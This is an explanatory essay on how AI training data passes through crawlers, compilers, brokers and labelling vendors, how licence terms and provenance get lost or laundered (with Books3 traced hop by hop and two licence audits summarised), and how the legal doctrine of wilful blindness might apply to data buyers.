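# Wilful blindness and laundered provenance in AI training data supply chains

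## The training-data supply chain and the terms used

The companies that train AI models (the developers) seldom gather all of their training data themselves. They download datasets compiled by researchers and archives of web pages, hire firms to collect or write material, and have recently begun to buy other companies' private files. An intermediary is anyone who passes data from its source to a developer. A dataset may go through several intermediaries, and at each handover the record of where it came from can be lost or replaced with a false one.

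The developer at the end of the chain may not mind a supplier's silence, because a full answer might make the data unusable. In law, wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Buyers of tin, tropical timber and goods from embargoed countries had the same incentive not to ask long before AI developers did, and governments have tried quite different remedies on them.

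### From the source to the training run

Training runs in stages, and the stages draw on different suppliers. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning then uses much smaller sets of examples, which people write or select to show the model how to respond. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Mahari and Longpre's *Discit ergo est* describes the supply chain behind these stages as layers of crawling, annotation and compilation that involve various organisations.

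A hobbyist might post a repair guide on a forum whose terms forbid commercial reuse. A crawler, a program that visits pages and copies them, saves the guide to a web-crawl archive. The best-known archive is run by Common Crawl, a non-profit that lets anyone download its copies of billions of pages. A compiler of open datasets then takes part of the archive, filters out spam and duplicates, mixes in other collections and posts the result online under a licence the compiler chooses. Another compiler may add that dataset to a larger one. By the time a developer downloads it, the guide is one record among billions. The record may still include the page's web address but probably not the forum's terms.

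Developers can also pay other companies for web content. Scraping firms fetch pages to order, often through large pools of internet addresses so that websites cannot easily recognise and block them. Search-API firms run queries on a search engine and resell the results in a form that software can read. Either way, a developer can obtain a site's contents without its own machines visiting the site.

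Data-labour vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake AI recruit people to write examples, grade a model's answers or draw up criteria for a good answer. These vendors have suppliers of their own. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who found Mercor through a job advertisement from a company named Crossing Hurdles. Mercor put her on a project where several hundred people wrote sample questions and ideal answers for a chatbot, which other workers then reviewed. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. On her next project she graded conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. A buyer two firms away from a worker probably knows little about that worker.

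Makers of synthetic data use one model to generate training material for another. The data's origins include the model that generated it, whatever that model learned from, and the terms on which its owner lets people use the output. Synthetic data can still look as if it has no earlier source, because it doesn't come directly from a website or human author. Several large developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output. Mahari and Longpre therefore include whether a language model was involved among the things to establish about any dataset.

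### The trade in company files and past work

The newest intermediaries broker company files. According to a summary by the news site Newsroom America, WIRED reported in November 2026 that brokers were pitching companies on selling their emails, documents, Slack messages and support tickets to AI labs for fees of up to $2 million.

That figure comes from sales pitches, and the completed sales on record are mostly far smaller. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), SimpleClosure, which helps failed startups wind down, began selling their data in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 deals by October. It expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, which suggests tens of thousands of dollars a deal. One founder, Keelan Miskell, received roughly $25,000 for the code of a crypto startup and was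 waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for its files in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

AI developers pay for defunct companies' chat messages because they want to build agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, and the public web contains few records of people doing office work. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A ticket notes the fault, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and the code repository holds the change. Together, these files give an agent a worked example of how to fix the problem.

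Data buyers also approach companies that are not bankrupt. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot, Mercor emailed Warmly's founder an offer of up to $300,000 for internal chats, code records, files and meeting transcripts. The founder turned down that offer and several similar ones. Other companies evidently accept such offers. Protege, a firm that helps companies judge whether their data is fit to sell, had handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period a year earlier.

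The lab at the end of such a deal doesn't always need the files themselves. Surge AI buys company archives to build what it calls "reinforcement-learning gyms", in which agents practise tasks. A lab that trains a model in one is using a product made from some company's correspondence, and may not be able to tell whose without asking.

The seller's right to sell is also doubtful. A Slack archive holds messages from employees and often information about customers, none of whom agreed to have their data used to train a model. SpaceX has discussed buying the customer records of defunct startups to train its chatbot Grok. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) points out that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell what it never had a right to. American employers have more freedom. Washington state legislator Mary Fosse, quoted in *Politicians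 Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026), complains that current state law lets employers treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". Her bill would forbid such sales even after the employer has removed names and other identifying details.

One sale did get public scrutiny. In August 2026 Google beat Mercor with a $10 million bid for the data of Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May. The data included, according to Newsroom America, 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. The flight attendants' union and 121 federal lawmakers objected. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that Google then agreed to leave out medical data, drug-test results, disciplinary records and identity documents, strip identifying details from the rest, submit the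 result to an independent assessor and make no attempt to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17. The sale got this scrutiny because the airline's assets went through a court where outsiders could object. When a small startup sells its Slack history through a broker, there is ordinarily no judge to review the sale and no union to contest it.

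Individual workers sell files as well. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a WIRED report from January 2026, OpenAI and Handshake AI asked contractors for real documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code from past or current jobs, along with the request that prompted each piece of work. OpenAI told the contractors to remove personal and confidential material first and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for doing so. Legal experts objected that this relies heavily on each contractor to judge what is confidential. A former employer might well judge differently, and the arrangement as reported includes no step for consulting that employer.

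The journalist Jules Roscoe describes receiving a similar offer in Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*. Handshake proposed $1,000 for each "case", a complete record of one story in at least fifty documents: the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, drafts, the editor's markup and any later correction. Much of that is not obviously a reporter's to sell, because the interviewees spoke to a journalist and the markup is an editor's work. Handshake works with eight AI labs, so a reporter who took the money might never learn which of them used the file.

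### What the buyer receives

Whichever route the data takes, the developer gets files, usually with a licence label. The label is a line on a download page or in a contract that sets the terms of use, for instance "research only". Mahari and Longpre found research or non-commercial licences on 23% of supervised training datasets, which pair an input with the desired answer. A label records the terms of whoever attached it, but the people whose work went into the dataset may have set stricter ones. Replacing a restrictive label with a permissive one is called licence laundering.

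A paid deal can add a warranty. *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, a guide for companies by the law firm Sidley, recommends that a training-data contract spell out the chain of title (who owns or controls each part of the dataset) and which models the buyer may train. The supplier should also promise that it has the right to license the data and that the permitted use will not infringe anyone's intellectual property. Contracts increasingly pair this promise with an indemnity, under which the supplier covers the cost if a third party sues. These clauses determine who pays if something goes wrong, but apart from the chain of title, they give the developer little information about the data. A promise from a startup about to shut down is also worth little if it has no money when the claim arrives.

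The developer usually lacks the source's own terms and an account of how someone collected the data. It may not know whether a crawler ignored a site's request to stay out, or whether a contractor had permission to upload a spreadsheet. Outlook Business notes that it remained unclear what warranties or audits OpenAI and Handshake had in place.

Such gaps matter more for data than for most goods because a model keeps working after its training data is deleted. Sidley makes this point about expired licences, and it applies equally when a bad origin is discovered late. Origin can also determine whether the training was lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but declined to extend that protection to a library that Anthropic had compiled from pirated sources. The case settled for about $1.5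 billion. A bought copy and a pirated copy of a book can contain identical text, so nobody could have told them apart by reading them.

### Provenance, prohibited data and hazardous data

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and on what terms. For the hobbyist's repair guide, that record would list the page's address, the crawl date, the forum's terms, and the names of the archive and each compiler.

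Laundered provenance means that the true origin of data is no longer visible, or has been replaced by a false one, so that restricted data looks unrestricted. This is sometimes deliberate, but it can also happen without anyone intending it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. Any of that AI output added to a dataset before the firings would have entered it as human work.

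Prohibited data is data that is unlawful to hold or to use for training, such as child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess in most countries. Hazardous data is data that can give a model dangerous capabilities, whether or not any law restricts it. A detailed laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily would qualify, even if a journal had lawfully published it. The two categories only partly overlap. A stolen customer list, for example, may be unlawful to use but give a model no dangerous capabilities. The problem with the list is how it was obtained, which its contents may not show, whereas a buyer with the right expertise could recognise the virus protocol as hazardous without knowing where the file came from.

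### What the buyer knew

Suppose a broker sells a developer the Slack history of a defunct startup that made software for clinics, and the startup had promised its customers never to share it. Whether the developer is liable depends partly on what state of mind, if any, the relevant rule requires, and lawyers distinguish several levels.

- Actual knowledge: the developer is aware of the promise, say because an employee has read the customer contract.
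- Recklessness: the developer is aware of a serious risk that such a promise exists, and buys anyway without good reason.
- Constructive knowledge, or "reason to know": a reasonable buyer would have known, perhaps because the folder names mentioned patients. It makes no difference whether the thought crossed anyone's mind.
- Strict liability: the developer is liable whatever it knew or intended.

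Wilful blindness has no rung of its own here, since courts that accept the doctrine generally treat it as equivalent to actual knowledge.

The choice of level changes what a sensible buyer does. If only actual knowledge counts, a developer that wants the data is better off not asking the broker about customer contracts, because an honest answer creates the liability. The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant to close this gap. Under constructive knowledge, the developer gains from asking what a reasonable buyer would ask, but perhaps not from asking more. Under strict liability, ignorance is no protection, so the developer should keep checking as long as the checks cost less than the liability they are likely to avert.

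That reasoning assumes that checking works, but it may not work for a dataset that has passed through a crawler, two compilers and a broker. Any purchase of training data therefore raises three questions: what the buyer knew, or what a court will treat it as having known; what it was required to check before buying; and what anyone in its position could have checked.

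## How a dataset's origin gets lost or falsified

How much a buyer could have checked depends on how much of a dataset's provenance record survives until the sale. Often little does, usually because someone copied the files without passing the record on. Copying a file copies all of its text, but the source's name, its terms and the date of collection may have to be passed on separately. Losing these details doesn't make the text any less useful for training a model.

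### Relabelling and merging

In relabelling, or licence laundering, a new holder republishes a dataset's files under a licence of their own choosing and drops any original terms. This happens to datasets with no stated terms as well as to those with restrictive ones. Under copyright, an author who grants nothing keeps every right, so a blank licence field is not permission to use the data.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that software uses to compare the meaning of sentences. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open datasets and models, lists it under Apache-2.0. This permissive licence lets anyone use the work for almost anything, including commercially, provided they keep the licence text and notices. The model's page also names 21 training datasets. Nine of them have no declared licence, and three have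 share-alike terms, which require anyone who distributes a derivative to release it on the same terms. At least 1,656 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, use the model. Their developers see "Apache-2.0" on the model's page and would have to look up all 21 datasets to learn that the model's licence may permit more than the datasets allow.

Merging combines many datasets into one corpus with a single name and often a single licence. Compilers mostly break the link between each document and its source through ordinary cleaning, when they strip out everything that isn't text, shuffle the documents and delete duplicates. If two sources contain the same article, the compiler keeps only one copy, which may be the one with the laxer terms. A buyer can later remove a single source only if the compiler tagged each document with its origin.

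### From research to commercial use

A researcher collects material for non-commercial study, under a permission or legal exception that covers only that purpose. A company then trains a product on it. The files can stay the same, but the non-commercial purpose is lost, and with it the condition that allowed the researcher to use the material.

Mahari and Longpre found that nearly a quarter of supervised datasets carry research-only or non-commercial terms, which suggests how much data could take this route. The wukong100m dataset has a licence that forbids commercial use and derivatives, yet Jewitt and colleagues found 89 models trained on it, none of which kept those terms. Licence terms also get lost when developers build software on a model. Upstage released its SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct model for non-commercial use only, but ai-gradio, an application that includes it, states no licence, so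 a business that adopts the application isn't told of the restriction.

### Rewriting and synthetic data

Anyone who has the original text can search for it in a dataset that has been relabelled or merged. Rewriting prevents this by removing both the citation to the source and the phrasing by which someone might have recognised it. A vendor's staff or software reword existing documents, such as textbook problems or a company's support tickets, and keep much the same content. The vendor's contract then describes the result as original work.

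Rewriting a text can be legitimate, since copyright protects how an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself, and a clearer version may train a better model. But some restrictions apply to the information, however it is worded. After a paraphrase, a trade secret is still secret, a patient's diagnosis is still private, and a virus protocol is just as dangerous. Rewriting such data removes evidence of its origin without fixing the problem, and a client two firms away from the writers is unlikely to see it happen.

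Synthetic data consists of a model's answers to prompts. The dataset's description may state only that a vendor generated it, and without the model's name, a buyer cannot look up the model's terms of use or training data. A developer's ban on using its model's outputs to train competitors is part of its contract with the account holder, so someone who gets the file third-hand may never have agreed to the ban or even know about it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley for the view that many such terms are legally fragile.

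Model outputs can also contain the source text itself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, assumed, as the plaintiff authors contended, that trained models had memorised books almost word for word. Anthropic had put filters between its models and the public, and nobody alleged that users received copies. If a model without such filters generates a synthetic dataset, the dataset could include passages from a book with only the model given as their source.

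Recognising a passage in a synthetic dataset would not establish its origin, because the generating model could have learned it from a bought copy, a pirated copy or a review that quoted it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which studies how readily models reproduce text they were trained on, encounters a similar problem. Its tests of Meta's Llama models use four public-domain books, including *The Great Gatsby*, and, as a control, a book published in 2025, after the models' training data ends. The paper acknowledges that this control is imperfect, because a new book may quote older text that was in the training data. Tests on the data or the model face the same difficulty, though they may still recover part of a lost origin.

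### Books3, hop by hop

Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, was relabelled, merged and moved into commercial use, and most of the people who handled it left documents behind.

Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, trace the books in Books3 to Bibliotik, a private tracker (a members-only index through which users share files). A site called The Eye hosted a copy of Bibliotik's contents. In 2020 Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released the books as plain text for language-model research. Much of the bibliographic record was missing from the start. The only metadata in Books3 was in the filenames, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), also from *Bartz*. Some filenames gave a title and an author, but the one for *Mathematics, Substance and Surmise* was "math".

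The next holder was EleutherAI, a research group that compiled the Pile, an 825-gibibyte corpus drawn from 22 sources. Books3 made up about an eighth of it. EleutherAI removed non-textual data, shuffled the documents and, on January 1, 2021, released the whole corpus under the MIT licence, another permissive licence that allows commercial use. The datasheet that names this licence also describes Books3 as "almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works". EleutherAI could license at most its own selection and processing, because the rights in the books belonged to authors and publishers who had not granted it any.

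EleutherAI did not hide any of this. The paper that introduced the corpus, *The Pile* (2021), sorts sources by whether the data was public, whether its collection complied with the host's terms, and whether the authors consented. It calls the use of Books3 consistent with the host's terms, but acknowledges that this is "somewhat misleading" because the owners had not authorised the host to post the books. The paper defends the use of copyrighted text as fair use, partly on the grounds that the project was non-commercial. That argument does not obviously extend to a company that uses the corpus commercially, as the MIT licence allows. The compilers also lacked the metadata to tell which texts were under copyright, so a cautious user could exclude whole components but not individual copyrighted works.

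A careful reader of EleutherAI's documents could therefore learn where the books came from, but most catalogues pass on the label, which does not give their source. On Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* lists the licence as "MIT" and credits someone other than Presser with adding the dataset. Its summary mentions that the files are "all of bibliotik", but the fields for how the data was collected and who wrote it contain only the placeholder "[Needs More Information]". TensorFlow's *the_pile_books3*, the entry for the same files in the catalogue of a Google software library, reads "No known license". *Training Data for Large Language Model* (2024), a Chinese-language survey, repeats "MIT" as the licence for the whole Pile.

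*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained its first Llama models only on "publicly available" data compatible with open-sourcing. Books made up 4.5% of the training mix, and the models went through them a little more than twice. Some of these books came from the Books3 section of the Pile, which the paper calls a publicly available dataset. Its description of the training data doesn't mention Bibliotik. The phrase was true, since anyone could download the Pile, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about rights rather than access. Meta kept using Books3 through the last minor versions of Llama 3, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, which cites the lawsuit *Kadrey v. Meta* among its sources. *YuLan* (2024), the paper on an open-source Chinese model, also lists Books3 and credits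 it to Presser and the Pile.

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes rebuilding Llama's training data from Meta's published account, so that others could train on something similar. The team included Books3 at first and removed it over copyright. Their table of the dataset's contents still lists 26 billion tokens (word fragments of roughly four characters each) of books. The remaining Project Gutenberg books would make up only about 3 billion, so the table presumably counts Books3 too. Other compilers made the SlimPajama corpus from RedPajama, and the Zyda corpus draws on SlimPajama. Weber and colleagues don't say whether either corpus began from the version with the pirated books. The survey that gives "MIT" for the Pile lists both RedPajama and SlimPajama under Apache-2.0.

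Hugging Face's card now marks the dataset as defunct because of reported copyright infringement. Jewitt and colleagues credit the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright holders, with forcing the withdrawal in 2023. The withdrawal stopped new downloads from that page, but existing copies remained in circulation.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, knew that Books3 consisted of pirated books when he downloaded it in January or February 2021, and that Anthropic later trained models on parts of it. Although Anthropic knew the dataset's origin, the poor record of its contents hurt the authors who sued. The court let them sue as a class over two other pirate libraries that Anthropic had downloaded, both of which came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs. It refused a class for Books3 because the filenames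 were not enough to work out whose books it contained, and several thousand files were empty or incomplete.

### What two audits measured

Books3 is one famous case, but it may be unusual. Jewitt et al. tried to measure how often licence information disappears across the open part of the supply chain.

For *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues assembled 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model that declares it as training data, and then to a GitHub application that loads the model. They classified the licence label at each stage by the obligations it imposes. In 62.3% of chains, at least one item has no declared licence. Of the chains that start with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% reach a model that has a licence, which tends to hide the gap downstream. A few old datasets cause most of this, with the top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounting for 89.5%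 of the cases in which a model acquires a licence that its dataset lacked. One of them, the image collection ImageNet-1K, feeds 243 models, of which 208 have a definite licence.

The other 87,639 chains have a recognised licence at every stage, which makes it possible to follow the terms.

| Type of term on the dataset or model | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 95.1% survive from dataset to application |
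| Every category that imposes obligations | Under 7% survive from dataset to application |
| Share-alike | 739 of 15,678 chains keep it to the end (4.7%) |
| Copyleft (derivatives must stay open) | 93.1% of transitions from dataset to model end in a permissive label |
| Use restrictions on the model StarCoder | 314 of 321 licensed applications drop them |

The 95.1% is weak evidence that developers follow dataset licences, because they tend to put a permissive licence on whatever they publish. An application built from a permissive dataset will therefore usually be permissive too, even if nobody along the way read the dataset's terms. Jewitt and colleagues note that a licence category can drop out at the model and reappear at the application by coincidence. The figures for terms with obligations are better evidence, because those terms seldom reappear by accident.

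*Permissive-Washing*, an audit by Jewitt and colleagues, began with all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 136,890 of them, or 7.1%, had any training dataset listed in their metadata, so a buyer can't use metadata to trace the rest back to their training data. Among datasets and models labelled with one of three common permissive licences, about 96% lacked the licence text that those licences require people to pass on. A few datasets had both the text and a copyright notice. The audit followed 58 links from these datasets to models and found the notice preserved in 16.

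Both audits track licence labels rather than legal rights. Courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, so dropping a share-alike label may break no rule. Some entries that *Don't Trust the Label* counts as undeclared are marked "other" and may have a real custom licence, so the 62.3% figure may be too high. Both studies cover only models that disclose their training data and that applications visibly use. *Permissive-Washing* mentions an earlier estimate that about 14% of models disclose their training data, double its own figure. Models that disclose could be better or worse documented than the rest, and Jewitt and colleagues decline to guess which. Neither sample includes the private trade in company files and vendor-written data.

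A label audit can also miss a false first label, because it only detects terms that change later in the chain. For example, the Hugging Face card for Books3 lists the licence as "MIT". If the model and the application also have permissive labels, the audit records that a permissive licence was preserved throughout the chain.

### How losses compound

A toy calculation shows what repeated handovers do. Suppose each holder who passes on a dataset has a 65% chance of keeping a restriction, independently of the others, and that nobody restores one that has gone. After three hops the chance that it survives is

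0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.27.

Nearly three quarters of restrictions would be gone, although each holder kept them about two times in three.

If half of all datasets start out restricted, a buyer three hops down who sees a dataset with no restriction on it learns little about its origin. Out of 1,000 datasets, 500 never had a restriction and about 363 had one and lost it. The chance that this dataset was originally restricted therefore falls only from 50% to 42% (363 in 863).

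These numbers are invented. The 65% is close to a real figure from Jewitt and colleagues, who found that 65.4% of licence categories survive the step from dataset to model. But their figure includes permissive licences, which nearly always survive, so 65% is too high for actual restrictions. In their data, at most 7% of restrictions survive two hops. If the survival rate is the same at each hop, that is at most about 26% a hop, and fewer than 2% would survive three.

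In practice, the chance that a licence survives varies widely from step to step. Licences written for machine learning, such as those that forbid use in surveillance, survive 55.8% of steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of steps from model to application. Copyleft licences survive 0.9% of steps from dataset to model and 39.0% of steps from model to application. Most of the loss happens at a single bad handover, so a supplier's good habits help little if the previous holder was careless.

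### Carelessness and intent

Most of the measured loss looks like carelessness rather than a large-scale cover-up. The best evidence is that people also drop records that are easy to keep. A permissive licence requires little more than keeping its text and a copyright notice, and someone trying to hide a dataset's origin gains nothing by omitting the notice on material that anyone may use. Yet Jewitt and colleagues found that only 121 of 2,104 links from properly documented models to applications preserved the notice. Large organisations do no better with their own releases, though they have no evident motive for leaving their names off them. Of 462 permissively labelled items from 15 prominent publishers on Hugging Face, seven had both the licence text and a notice.

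Website design probably explains much of the difference in licence documentation between applications and datasets or models. GitHub's conventions lead programmers to include a licence file, and 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications in the audit had both the licence text and a copyright notice. On Hugging Face, the licence is mainly a field to fill in on a description page, and only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had both.

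Relabelling restrictive terms as permissive is harder to excuse, because it benefits the person who does it. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who face terms they cannot satisfy either label their own work as permissively licensed or drop the licence. Some of these developers may not know that the terms apply to them and others may know, but the label looks the same either way.

Evidence of intent has to come from sources other than label audits, such as internal messages. The finding about Mann's knowledge rests on a court record, which also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully. The Books3 chain as a whole does not show a common plan. EleutherAI named the tracker in its own documents, and some of the same people later worked on a corpus limited to public-domain and openly licensed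 text, described in *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025).

Whether a dataset's origin was lost or falsified matters mainly when a buyer questions the supplier. A careless supplier may still have the missing record or may honestly say it doesn't know, and either reply is useful, but a supplier that falsified the origin will have a false answer ready.

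## Wilful blindness: when the law treats ignorance as knowledge

A buyer who suspects that a supplier will lie or tell an unwelcome truth may prefer not to ask. Courts developed the doctrine of wilful blindness to deal with people who avoid asking, first in nineteenth-century England and then in the United States.

### The American test

Charles Jewell drove a car over the US border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the boot and the back seat. He testified that he did not know the marijuana was there, which may have been true. But there was evidence that he knew about the compartment, knew facts suggesting what was in it, and avoided finding out so that he would have a defence if he was caught. The statutes applied only to someone who imported or possessed the drug "knowingly". The trial judge told the jury that it could convict anyway if Jewell's ignorance resulted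 "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

In *U.S. v. Jewell* (1976), a majority of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the jury instruction on deliberate ignorance. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of.

For the second reason the court relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes drafted by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a person knows a fact if "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The section doesn't mention avoidance. A buyer who is nearly sure that a dataset is stolen has knowledge under it even if the buyer never dodged a question. Jewell's jury, by contrast, heard a good deal about avoidance and,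 in the passage at issue, nothing about probability. (US export-control rules later built the high-probability wording into their own definition of knowledge.)

The Supreme Court combined the two halves in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011; full text on FindLaw), a patent case. The French company SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patent, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers to an American company.

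SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its American customers to infringe, which requires knowledge of the infringement. Eight of the nine justices held that wilful blindness was enough, and that it has two parts:

1. The defendant must personally have believed it highly probable that a certain fact was true.
2. The defendant must have taken deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

The judgment puts no figure on "high probability", but it does distinguish wilful blindness from the lesser faults of recklessness and negligence. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent one should have known of the risk but didn't. The lower court had found against Pentalpha because the company "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and disregarding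 it takes no active effort.

Pentalpha lost anyway, largely because it didn't tell the lawyer where the fryer's design came from. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many US patents and knew that products made for other markets rarely carry US patent markings. The justices could think of no reason for Sham to withhold the design's origin except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. A developer that commissions a legal review of a dataset without disclosing where it got the files would be in much the same position.

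The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, adds two limits. Jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed that the fact was false, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". A gullible buyer who accepts a ridiculous story therefore has a defence if the jury is convinced that the buyer believed it.

### Blind-eye knowledge in English law

English judges usually speak of "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who put a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen. The leading case concerned the *Star Sea*, a cargo ship that caught fire in May 1990 and whose crew failed to put the fire out. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had knowingly sent an unfit ship to sea, with an incompetent master and defective dampers that should have helped contain the fire.

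The insurers lost in the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). Lord Clyde held that wilful blindness required the owners to have at least suspected the truth, preferred not to know it and refused to look into it. The trial judge had not found that anyone whose state of mind was attributed to the owners suspected either problem. Lord Scott's version, quoted in the case summary *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others*, combines a suspicion that certain facts may exist with a decision not to take any step to confirm them.

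English judges have narrowed the meaning of "suspicion", which sounds weaker than a belief in a high probability. Rhind (2023), a tax litigator, discusses *CPR Commercials*, in which a tribunal accepted that blind-eye knowledge can make an error in a tax document deliberate. The suspicion must be firmly grounded and directed at specific facts. General unease about the scraping industry would not meet that standard, but a well-founded suspicion that a particular broker had stolen a particular archive probably would.

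The tests differ more on what counts as avoidance. The Supreme Court refers to deliberate actions, while Lord Scott treats a decision to do nothing as enough. The difference may be small in practice, because Sham's most damaging act was keeping silent. English judges also look at motive. In a passage discussed in Solicitors Journal's *Wilful blindness*, Lord Hobhouse distinguished blind-eye knowledge from gross negligence by the reason the person did not find out. To have blind-eye knowledge, the person must have preferred not to know for certain, rather than merely been lazy.

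### What a company knows

These tests concern a person's state of mind, but most buyers of training data are companies, so a court has to decide whose beliefs count as the company's. That was easy for Pentalpha, because its chief executive had made the relevant decisions. American federal courts generally attribute to a company what any employee learns while doing their job. English courts tend to ask whose state of mind the particular rule treats as the company's, and this is often someone fairly senior.

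Deciding what a company knew is harder when several employees each know only some of the relevant facts. Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a case brief, describes a customer, James McDonough, who withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions. Each time, he presented two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had a duty to report cash transactions above that amount but filed no reports. Some employees knew about the withdrawals but not the duty, while others knew about the duty. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees".

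The First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). It reasoned that large companies divide work into small pieces and should not escape liability just because they divide knowledge in the same way.

Other courts have resisted this idea of "collective knowledge", reasoning that combining what different employees knew does not create a guilty state of mind if none of them had one. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a jury find knowing fraud against the government by pooling employees' knowledge. English law is similar. In *Stanford International Bank Ltd v HSBC Bank Plc* (2020), the liquidators of a bank that had run a Ponzi scheme accused HSBC of dishonestly turning a blind eye to it. The High Court struck out that allegation because the liquidators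 had not identified any individual at HSBC with the necessary state of mind.

A developer could easily end up in the Bank of New England's position. In the earlier example of the clinic-software startup, suppose one of the developer's engineers knows where the Slack archive came from, and a lawyer in another office knows the startup promised never to share it. Neither suspects that the sale breaks a promise, but the *Bank of New England* approach would combine what they know and treat the developer as knowing it. Wilful blindness still fits the example badly, because someone has to decide to avoid finding out. If an executive kept the engineer and the lawyer apart to stop them comparing notes, the executive's own state of mind would be enough.

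### The dispute over equal blame

The majority in *Jewell* treated it as settled that deliberate ignorance is as bad as knowledge. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender disputed this in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994). They accept that some wilfully ignorant people are as blameworthy as those who know, but deny that all of them are. They also object that courts change a statute requiring knowledge when they convict an ignorant person under it. Anthony Kennedy made a similar objection in his dissent in *Jewell* and again, 35 years later, as the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*. In his view, "willful blindness is not knowledge", and legislators can say so in the statute if they want to punish it.

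David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) divides people who stay ignorant into foxes and ostriches, according to their motive. A fox has decided to do wrong and arranges not to know as part of the plan. An ostrich avoids the truth because facing it would be painful. Foxes are at least as blameworthy as people who act with full knowledge, since they are just as willing to do harm and have also prepared an excuse. It is harder to judge how blameworthy ostriches are.

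Suppose a procurement manager suspects that an archive contains patients' messages and avoids asking, but would have cancelled the purchase if she had learned the truth. A manager who buys the archive knowing about the messages shows that patients' privacy will not stop the deal. That isn't true of the first manager, so punishing both as knowing wrongdoers ignores a real moral difference. This seems to be the most serious problem for the claim that they are equally to blame, because it remains even if everything the prosecution says about her suspicion and avoidance is true.

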